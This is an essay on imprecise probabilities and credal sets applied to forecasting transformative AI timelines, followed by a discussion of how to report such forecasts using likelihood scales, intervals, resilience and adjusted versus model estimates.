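The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that such preferences are common in experiments, though some studies have found them less often than economists usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain these preferences differently. People may suspect that whoever offers a bet has some control over the odds, and someone who suspects this can avoid the mystery urn while reasoning with ordinary probabilities.

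### What a credal set contains

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed representing a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. For the mystery urn, the set could contain one distribution for each possible number of red balls. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. Drawing red therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for the mystery urn, while both are 0.5 for the known urn.

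Suppose a forecaster's credal set gives transformative AI by 2040 a lower probability of 10% and an upper probability of 40%. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted such figures as betting prices. On his interpretation, the forecaster would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and would sell one for 40 cents or more. At 25 cents she would neither buy nor sell. She would also refuse to buy at 24 cents, whereas someone who thought 25 cents was exactly fair would buy at that price.

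The philosopher James Joyce compares a credal set to a committee. Each member has a complete set of precise opinions and revises them in the ordinary way when new evidence comes in. The committee's interval is the range of its members' answers.

Such a set can come from calculations that disagree. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators, which put his probability of developing heart disease within ten years at 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. He could average these to get 36%, but Gilboa and Marinacci think it may be more rational to admit that he doesn't know where in that range his risk lies.

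Precise estimates can also produce an interval if nobody knows how the events are related. Say a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will pass a demanding research test by 2032 and a 70% chance that investment will hold up until then. The chance of both could be anything from 20% to 50%. Multiplying the two estimates to get 35% assumes the events are independent.

Sometimes a single distribution implies knowledge that the forecaster doesn't have. Suppose she knows only that some AI ability doubles every 4 to 12 months. If she spreads her probability evenly over that range, there is a 50% chance that a doubling takes eight months or less. The same range can be stated as one to three doublings a year, with eight months per doubling equal to 1.5 doublings a year. If she spreads her probability evenly over these rates instead, the chance that a doubling takes eight months or less is 75%. Chandler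 argues from this kind of case in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that no single distribution can represent having no opinion about a quantity. A credal set can include both distributions, which makes the probability 50% to 75%.

When someone states a credal set, the range of probabilities is her considered opinion. A range from someone who thinks there is a right number but hasn't worked it out is not a credal set, and neither is an 80% interval for the arrival date, which comes from one distribution.

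### Learning from failures

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model shows how a credal set can learn from data. Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Walley adds s imaginary trials but doesn't say how many of them succeeded. If a share t of them did, the probability after r successes in n real trials is (r + st)/(n + s), and the credal set contains every value of t between 0 and 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the resulting lower and upper probabilities:

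r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, the interval runs from r/(n + 2) to (r + 2)/(n + 2), and Laplace's answer is its midpoint.

| Record | Lower | Laplace | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 failures | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| 65 failures | 0% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 65 failures, 1 success | 1.5% | 3% | 4.4% |

The model's answer also doesn't depend on how many options the forecaster lists. In an example Bernard takes from Walley, someone draws six marbles from a bag and one is red. With s = 2, the chance that the next is red is 12.5% to 37.5%, however many other colours she lists. Laplace's rule, extended to several colours, gives 25% if she lists "red" and "other", but 20% if she lists four colours.

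For AI research, the 65 failures up to 2020 give a probability of 0% to 3% for success in the following year. Over m years, the upper probability with s = 2 is

1 − n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)),

so the chance of success by the end of 2036, which Laplace's rule put at 20%, becomes 0% to 35%. The lower figure stays at zero until the first success, when nobody needs the forecast any more. The model can therefore suggest a ceiling for an event that has never happened, but it can't support even the modest claim that the event is at least 2% likely.

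The ceiling depends heavily on s. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) apply the model to equipment with back-up components and find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable there. After ten failures in a row, those values give ceilings from 9% to 50%.

Choosing a single prior isn't any easier. Troffaes and his co-authors give the example of a system with four components and 36 recorded failures, none of which disabled all four. The estimated chance that a failure would disable all four was 0.1% with one standard prior and 2.5% with another, a variation they call "somewhat alarming".

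### Sets that never learn

The model can learn only because s is fixed. Bernard points out that if s has no upper limit, the set grows to include every possible prior, and the interval stays at 0% to 100% no matter how much data comes in. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Suppose a forecaster sees a result that is four times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. A committee member who started at p moves to 4p/(1 + 3p). Members at 0% and 100% don't move, and every value in between is still represented, so an interval of 0% to 100% doesn't change. An interval of 10% to 60% becomes 31% to 86%, which is slightly wider, but after three such results it is 88% to 99%.

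Complete ignorance seems to require the widest interval, 0% to 100%, but evidence can't narrow that interval. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes a proof by Walley that only the 0%-to-100% model satisfies two basic principles for representing ignorance. His practical solution was to use sets of distributions that are nearly as wide but that evidence can still narrow, like the imprecise Dirichlet model.

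Even these can fail if the data are indirect. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that some nearly ignorant sets stay as wide as possible when people can't directly observe what they care about. For example, suppose we test a machine to learn how often it works. If the test is perfect, one failure refutes the claim that the machine always works. But if the test sometimes reports failures by mistake, a machine that always works could produce even a long run of reported failures, so the data never force the most extreme priors in the set to change. AI forecasters are in a similar position, since they observe test scores, not how close the world is to a transformation.

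Defenders of credal sets mostly reply that nobody should start with the widest interval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susanna Rinard holds this view and thinks total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets, but Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, thinks the problem is quite general. To avoid inertia in a timeline, a forecaster has to rule out some probabilities before seeing the data, so she needs reasons for the ends of her interval just as she would for a single number.

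### Evidence that widens an interval

A credal set sometimes gets wider whatever the evidence turns out to be, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's best-known example involves a painted coin. Suppose an employee of an AI company knows whether its unreleased model passed a research test, and a forecaster's probability that it passed runs from 10% to 90%. The employee paints over both sides of a fair coin, writes the true result on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it.

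Before the toss, she gives heads exactly 50%. The coin lands with "passed" showing, which means it landed heads if the model passed and tails if it failed. Her probability for heads is therefore now 10% to 90%. If "failed" had been showing, the coin would have landed heads only if the model had failed, and the range would have been the same. She knew before looking that her 50% would widen to that range either way.

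The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends her by looking at the whole committee. A member who is 90% sure that the model passed should treat "passed" as strong evidence for heads, and one who is 90% sure that the model failed should treat "passed" as evidence for tails. Each member reasons correctly, and they disagree about heads only because they already disagreed about the model. The example still shows that the width of an interval isn't a reliable measure of how little evidence someone has.

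### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no one can explain how a rational person should act on an interval of probabilities. He admits, though, that precise probabilities can seem absurd. If a stranger has just pulled a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it is hard to see why anyone should be 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

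Suppose a forecaster's probability for transformative AI by 2040 is a range from 10% to 80%. Someone tells her about two bets, then offers them one after the other.

| | It arrives by 2040 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will therefore want at least one of them. But each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in her interval and a negative one at others, so it seems she may refuse both. She would then gain nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

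Elga considers several ways the bettor could avoid this. She could bet as if her probability were 45%, the middle of the interval. But if her evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45. She could drop the committee members who disagree with her first decision, but then refusing bet A would make her more confident that transformative AI is coming, although she has learned nothing about AI. Or she could judge her choices as a sequence. Whether she may refuse bet B would then depend on whether someone had offered her bet A a minute ago, even though that offer doesn't change what she could win or lose now.

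Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not rule out one cautious rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. If an agent who follows this rule accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B. Since she can foresee this, she accepts both.

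But the same rule can require her to pay to avoid information. In the painted-coin example, suppose she can win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. Before she looks at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 to her. After she looks, its worst-case value is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10, or −$7.50, so she will refuse it. Under this rule, she should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may allow her to refuse both bets. Refusing both also leaves her no poorer, whereas the incoherent forecasters in the first section lost money whatever happened. She misses out on the $5 only if she considers each bet separately, and in Elga's example she has every opportunity to consider them together.

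### Scoring an interval

Intervals are also harder to grade than single probabilities. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that scores each forecast with a single number gives them the same incentive to report intervals honestly.

Suppose a forecaster's honest interval is 10% to 40%, and we average the Brier scores for the two ends. She scores 0.585 if the event happens and 0.085 if it doesn't. If she had said 25%, she would have scored 0.5625 or 0.0625, which is better in both cases, so she has no reason to report the interval. We could instead score only the end that is closer to what happened. She would then score 0.36 or 0.01, but she could also answer "0% to 100%" to every question and get a perfect score of zero.

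If we keep using the Brier score for single probabilities, other scores for intervals have one of these two problems. Either some single probability scores at least as well as the interval whatever happens, or someone who has a single probability can expect a better score by pretending to have an interval.

Defenders of intervals can answer that this limits how we can grade forecasts but gives no reason to think people have precise beliefs. We could give an interval a range of scores, one for each probability in it, though we couldn't always say which of two forecasters did better. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gets around the earlier result by making the score partly random. The person using the forecast explains how she might turn a set into a single forecast, for example by averaging it or by preparing for the worst case. She then picks one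 of these methods at random to score the forecast. A forecaster does best by reporting her whole set honestly if she judges her own prospects by the same methods, but otherwise she has no such incentive.

Intervals may also contain useful information that single numbers leave out. Lyon (2017) reports empirical results that support using vague credences to make a group's combined estimate more accurate. But a single probability still has a practical advantage, because people can score it next year without first agreeing on how to interpret it.

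### One number and its resilience

A forecaster can give a precise probability and still show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose Farah and Gus both give transformative AI by 2040 a 50% chance. Farah thinks a year's evidence will move her to 48% or 52%, and Gus thinks it will move him to 25% or 75%, but neither can predict the direction. Farah's 50% is much more resistant to new evidence than Gus's, a property that the philosopher Brian Skyrms called "resiliency" and that is now usually called "resilience".

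Both expect a Brier score of 0.25 if they forecast today. If they wait a year, Farah expects 0.2496 and Gus expects 0.1875. The improvement is the square of the expected move, so it is 0.02² = 0.0004 for Farah and 0.25² = 0.0625 for Gus. If each had to make an expensive decision that depended on the date, Gus would have a much better reason to wait.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of imprecise probabilities in forecasting, recommends stating a precise number along with its resilience. Gus could write, "50%, but I expect a year's evidence to move me by about 25 points." He should say what kind of evidence he means, because an hour's thought might move him much less than a year of results from AI companies. Lewis objects that rounding or vagueness throws information away. A forecaster who believes 12% but says 10% adds only 0.0004 to her expected Brier score, but someone who multiplies that 10% by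 the damage a disaster would do will underestimate the expected loss by a sixth.

However, resilience and precision are separate properties, as four bets show.

| | Little will change before the bet is settled | Someone will reveal the answer or the odds next month |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | A fair coin that someone will toss in 2030 | A fair coin that someone has already tossed and covered |
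| An interval | A ball from a mystery urn that stays sealed until 2030 | A ball from a mystery urn whose contents someone will count next month |

The probability for the coin that someone has already tossed is precise but has almost no resilience, while the interval for the sealed urn is wide but nobody expects it to change before 2030. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that resilience can't by itself justify preferring a bet on the known urn. If both urns have a 50% chance of red and the bets are for the same prize, their expected values are equal, regardless of what might have changed the probabilities later.

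### The argument over AI timelines

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) defends intervals in *Should you go with your best guess?* because he thinks a forecaster who says "50%, but not very resilient" has still made a judgement that her evidence may not support.

DiGiovanni's main example is whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might help developers who ignore it. A person could think hard about this and still be unable to say which effect is more likely, without believing that they are equally likely. DiGiovanni illustrates the difference with an open letter in favour of a pause, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. If the number rose to 40,000, someone at exactly 50% should then slightly favour the pause. Someone with a wide interval would also revise every probability in it, but could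 still have no overall view.

DiGiovanni has made the same argument about the *AI 2027* model. If a forecaster choosing an input has no good reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50, he thinks she should keep the whole range from 40 to 50. He still thinks AI is progressing fast enough to make a median of 2060 for AGI unreasonable compared with 2030. But he would use wider intervals for events with less precedent, and AGI has very little.

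Critics replied that DiGiovanni's argument would apply to any unprecedented event, although forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. Some also complained that a person who won't give a median hasn't really given a probability. One *AI 2027* author agreed that nobody could pin down the model's inputs precisely, but still thought the model useful for showing how the team had reasoned. DiGiovanni sees that as a reason to publish the imprecision too.

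Lewis notes that forecasters' precise estimates on hard geopolitical questions have done better than chance, and he takes this as a reason to trust similar judgements elsewhere. DiGiovanni accepts the record but doubts that we can infer from it how much precision is justified on unfamiliar questions. The XPT's results for AI don't settle this, because nobody knows what intervals the superforecasters would have given, or whether those intervals would have contained the right answers while being narrow enough to be useful.

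It is also hard to say why an interval should run from 10% to 40% and not from 9% to 41%. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. A forecaster could instead weight the probabilities in the interval by how plausible each seems and take the average. DiGiovanni answers that the weights are often as hard to justify as the original number. This is fair if the forecaster has no view about the weights. But if she thinks 15% is much more plausible than 39%, an interval that treats them alike leaves that belief out.

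### When the choice matters

The two approaches often lead to the same action. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if transformative AI has more than a 2% chance of arriving by 2035. A forecaster who says 25% and one who says 10% to 40% will both take it. They could disagree only if the threshold were inside the interval. At a threshold of 20%, the forecaster with one number would still act, while the one with an interval would need a further rule for deciding with a credal set.

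Publishing the results of several rival models side by side is also close to stating a credal set. If one model gives 1% and another 50%, supporters of a single distribution and supporters of a set can both publish those two figures and revise them in the same way. They disagree about whether the modeller must then weight the figures and combine them into one, as she did in the earlier example to get 25.5%.

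Relative uncertainty grows when a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain steps. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. If each step could instead be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the result could be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.7%, a more than elevenfold range. A forecaster who is slightly too precise about each step can therefore be far too precise in reporting 1.6%.

For AI milestones due in the next year or two, a single number with its resilience seems better, because forecasters can score it and learn from their mistakes. Intervals are easier to defend for the link between those milestones and transformative AI, where nobody has a track record. In the third section's example, the forecaster put that link at 40% and her critic put it at 4%. If she can defend her 50% for the milestone but has no good reason to prefer 40% to 4% for the link, she would do better to give a range of 2%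 to 20% for transformative AI than a single estimate of 20%.

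## How should a forecaster report the estimate?

A forecaster has to report her estimate in a form that other people can repeat without changing its meaning. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published new forecasts of when there would be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that all its authors thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. About a week later Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) had a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and a reader could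 take "may" to mean 5% or 60%.

### One forecast in seven formats

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the authors of *Probing the Improbable*, discusses this problem in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His main example is Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. The table gives the same forecast in seven formats. (The confidence rating is invented.)

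| Format | The forecast | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | That there is only a 27% chance of arrival by then |
| Median | 2030 | That there is a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 |
| Median and 80% interval | 2030 (2027 to after 2050) | Where in the interval most of the probability lies |
| Probabilities by date | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 | How much of the last 24% is "never" |
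| Full distribution | A curve that peaks in 2028 and has a long right tail | What evidence is behind it |
| Words and a confidence rating | "Likely by 2033, low confidence" | Whether "likely" means 60% or 90% |
| Scenario | A story in which it arrives in 2027 | How probable the story is |

Ord thinks reporting a single year is the worst choice. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to understand "between three and five". He also says people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

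Newspapers have made mistakes of this kind with Kokotajlo's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several articles from around the start of 2026 that implied its authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. This made the change look a year bigger, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Others mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's.

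A median with an interval is much better, but it can still leave out the probability a planner needs. If there is a 10% chance of arrival by some point in 2027 and a 50% chance by some point in 2030, the chance of arrival by January 2029 could be anything from 10% to 50%. Ord gets the 28% from the full curve, by adding up the probability within the current US presidential term. Giving the probability of arrival by each of three or four dates may be the best compromise, since these figures are almost as easy to print as an interval and a reader can use them directly.

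Scenarios without probabilities show how one event leads to another, which the other formats do not. But any detailed story is improbable. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team based the broad outline on what it thought most likely, then had to fill in details it considered unlikely. The team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the exact goals of the AIs in the story.

A scenario also tends to place events too early, even when its author picks the most likely outcome at every step. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Broad timelines*, one person compares *AI 2027* to a project that will probably take six months but takes only four in a step-by-step plan. Suppose the project has four one-month steps, each with a 25% chance of a two-month delay. With no delays, which is the most likely outcome, the project takes four months. But the chance of that is only 32%, and the average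 is six months. Readers therefore also need to know how likely the author thinks it is that events will move that fast.

### Does disagreement call for a broad distribution?

Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He argues that a distribution about this broad is "the correct epistemic response to the lasting expert disagreement".

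Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI an 80% chance by 2035, and someone she considers equally likely to be right gives it 20%. If she weighs the two views equally, she should say 50%. To stay near 80%, she would have to be almost certain that the other person is the one who is wrong, which contradicts her view that they are equally likely to be right. Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are already broad, including those of people known for short timelines.

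Experts may disagree about dates partly because they define transformative AI differently. Ord describes his threshold with three examples: AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Broad timelines* thought these could happen years apart and would need separate distributions. If one expert gives 2030 for the doubled pace of progress and another gives 2045 for AI that could take over, they might agree about both events. Averaging their forecasts would then give a broad distribution that doesn't describe either one.

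Ord accepts that one of his examples could occur without the others, but he wants to forecast the deadline for work on AI safety and knows of no precise definition that captures it. With a precise threshold such as "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", he says, forecasters get stuck on the last 1%, which may include jobs that the law reserves for people. This is a good reason for him to plan with a vague threshold, but a weaker reason to publish forecasts that use one, because readers can't score those forecasts or safely combine them with anyone else's.

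Definitions can't explain all the disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast that same 99% threshold, but their medians were far apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests one cause. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but have different timelines because one of them thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Averaging makes sense for this kind of disagreement because both people are forecasting the same event.

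A forecaster also needs a reason to report a broad distribution. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that some event happens in the next 20 years and a 10% chance that it happens in the 80 years after that, with each probability spread evenly over its period. A forecaster who reports this expects a logarithmic score of about 3.5 for predicting the year, where lower is better. If she spreads her probability evenly over the whole century to seem humble, she expects 4.6. Disagreement among experts doesn't show how broad the distribution should be either. Ord's choice of 100 years for the upper end is a judgement about the far future, and someone could dispute it as easily as a median.

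Combining experts also doesn't remove an error they share. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If every expert's dates are five years too late, a mixture of their distributions will be broad but still about five years too late. Ord's interval is very wide, but it starts around 2029, so arrival in 2027 would have surprised him more than it would have surprised Kokotajlo.

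Ord is right that a forecaster shouldn't ignore people who know as much as she does, but she should first check that they are forecasting the same thing she is. She should then say how much of her distribution's width comes from their disagreement and how much comes from doubts about her own models.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord says that the best short summary of when transformative AI will arrive is "We don't know". He adds that this doesn't let a government minister pick whichever date is convenient, just as a mayor can't ignore a volcano because some experts think it will stay quiet for ten years. But the summary leaves out information that someone deciding what to do before 2029 would want. Ord thinks it fits both his distribution and Kokotajlo's, yet Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, while Ord gave about 10% for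 his own threshold.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

Two large institutions report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, follows a guidance note from 2010. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose current version dates from 2015. The two documents assign different numbers to probability words.

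| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 could call it "likely" under ICD 203 but only "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. If she uses these words, she has to say whose definitions she is using.

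The IPCC's confidence ratings run from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much good evidence there is, how consistent it is and how far experts agree. The panel's 2021 report shows why the separate rating is useful. It gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. A forecaster could rate confidence in different parts of a timeline in the same way, because they may have much better evidence that transformative AI won't arrive within a year than that it will arrive within fifty.

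The system's likelihood ranges overlap, so "likely" technically includes 99%, though few readers would guess that. It is also unclear whether a reader who sees "very likely, low confidence" should lower the probability, widen the range around it or ignore the confidence rating. The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed connecting the two scales, so that a wider probability range gets a higher confidence rating. A forecaster could then have low confidence that the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is between 45% and 55%, and high confidence that it is between 10% and 90%.

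ICD 203 addresses an old problem in intelligence work, which is that people can agree on a word for a probability while meaning different numbers. In 1951 an American report judged that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the report, later recalled that he had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The directive gives each likelihood term a range of probabilities. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

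However, this rule doesn't tell readers what the confidence level means. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that a confidence level mixes how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. A forecaster can state the last of these, called resilience, as a number instead of calling it "medium confidence".

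The terms also lose information. Friedman, Tetlock and others rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match categories such as those in ICD 203. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Neither scale works well for the small probabilities that matter for very early arrival. The lowest category in ICD 203 starts at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest covers both 0.9% and one in a million.

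### What readers understand

Defining the words doesn't ensure that readers use the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages what probability they thought sentences from IPCC reports expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the sentences included the numerical range next to the word, more answers matched the official definitions, and people distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was similar in every country.

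*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 people received probabilities as words, numbers or both. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the official meanings than words alone. Adding words to the numbers didn't improve agreement further. A forecaster who writes "likely (55–80%)" could therefore probably drop "likely" without confusing anyone, and could give a more exact figure if she has one.

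Some forecasters worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how uncertain they are. There is some evidence that they would lose less trust by giving a numerical range than by writing "but this is very uncertain". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website, on topics including unemployment, migration and global warming. Some participants saw a figure alone, others saw it with a numerical range, and others read a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but the range reduced trust only slightly, if at all, while the verbal warning reduced it more. These were facts about the present with fairly narrow ranges, so the results don't show how people would react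 to a range of 3 to 100 years.

Readers can misunderstand the range. In three studies from 2015, Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found that people differ a lot in how they think probability is distributed within a range. More numerate people were more likely to imagine a bell curve, and adding a best estimate made that reading more common. A bell curve is wrong for most timelines. Someone who sees Ord's estimate given as "2038, 80% interval 2029 to 2126" and puts the peak in the middle of the interval will think his most likely date is in the 2070s. In the same studies, simple graphs made people's interpretations more alike, so it may be worth printing a small chart with the interval.

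Forecasters have no agreed way to state their estimates in conversation. One commenter on Ord's essay had been telling friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", but found this vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another person proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for the test scores of students they admit. The first commenter thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people. Nobody in that exchange had tested these suggestions. Ord's version still relies on "probably", which a forecaster would do better to replace with her number.

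### One's own model or an adjusted view

Readers also need to know whether an estimate allows for flaws in the forecaster's model that she can't identify. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) describes two conventions. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust that number for unidentified flaws. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at 0% under the first convention and 20% under the second.

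Ngo recommends that forecasters talk about their model where possible, for example by saying "I see very few plausible paths to survival". He would also choose wording that stays true whether one allows more or less for the unknown, and say what convention any number follows. In his example of what can go wrong, one person says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the other replies that nobody can predict the future well enough to be so sure. They argue about how much anyone can know, and both get frustrated without ever discussing AI. Ngo says the same thing happened in his own debates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

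If someone does give numbers under Knightian norms, Ngo thinks the best format has three parts. For example, a forecaster might report that her models give a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040 and a 25% chance that it doesn't, and reserve 15% for possibilities the models can't handle. This is more informative than a single number, but Ngo admits that he and others often add the reserved part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. Someone who thinks arrival by 2040 needs proving would report 60%, and someone who thinks the opposite needs proving would report 75%. Anyone who has to make a decision must still divide the 15%, so the forecaster should say how she would divide it.

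Some commenters on LessWrong doubted that wording was the main problem. One thought the two sides disagreed about how to reason about AI, and that more careful wording would only hide the disagreement. Another suggested listing the circumstances in which a model would fail. That would help with many errors, though Ngo replied that the hardest cases are those where the model's concepts turn out to be the wrong ones. Someone else pointed out that doubting a model makes a forecast more moderate only if the forecaster's fallback estimate is more moderate.

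Adjusting for a model's flaws is different from adjusting for other people's opinions, and Ngo keeps the two separate. If forecasters adjust for each other's opinions before publishing, their agreement can mislead readers. Suppose three people's own models give 50%, 10% and 10%. The first publishes 50%. The second averages that with her own 10% and publishes 30%. The third averages the two published figures to get 40%, averages this with his own 10%, and publishes 25%. The published figures average 35%, but the figures from their own models average 23%, because the first person's opinion has been counted several times. One commenter on Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to his own view to avoid these "deference cascades".

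The adjusted number can also be a poor guide to action. A comment on *Ingroup deference*, a post about when to trust one's own community, gives the example of someone who thinks her plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If she weights the two views equally and averages each number separately, she gets a 50% chance of earning $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if she is right and $10 if the experts are right, so its expected value is $455. Using the $275 figure, she would wrongly reject the plan if it cost $400. A single adjusted probability does not show that the plan would earn the most in the cases where it is most likely to succeed.

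Publishing both the model's estimate and the forecaster's adjusted one avoids most of these problems. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Project model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Because he published both sets of figures, readers can work out what the adjustment implies. For example, if he gave the model an 80% chance of being right, his probabilities if it was wrong would be 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2035. A reader who disagrees with those can replace them and keep the rest.

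### A worked report

Here is an invented report, dated 1 January 2027, on one version of transformative AI. This version resembles the second item in Karnofsky's definition, but adds a deadline for each probability and a way to settle the question.

| Item | What the forecaster reports |
|---|---|
| Threshold | AI, with robots where necessary, can do jobs that made up at least half of paid employment in OECD countries in 2026, at no more than the cost of employing people. Employers need not have adopted it. |
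| Who decides | Three of five labour economists, whom she names in advance |
| Main figures | 10% by the end of 2030, 35% by 2035, 50% by 2040, 62% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| Never | 8% |
| 80% interval | From the end of 2030 to some time after 2100 |
| Condition | No government or company action stops the development of leading AI systems for more than a year |
| Evidence | METR's time horizons, mostly for software; company revenues; about ten earlier technologies. Almost nothing on physical work. |
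| Her record | 60 scored forecasts of AI results within a year, none on employment and none over longer periods |
| Expected revision | The 35% for 2035 will typically move by at least 7 points in a year |

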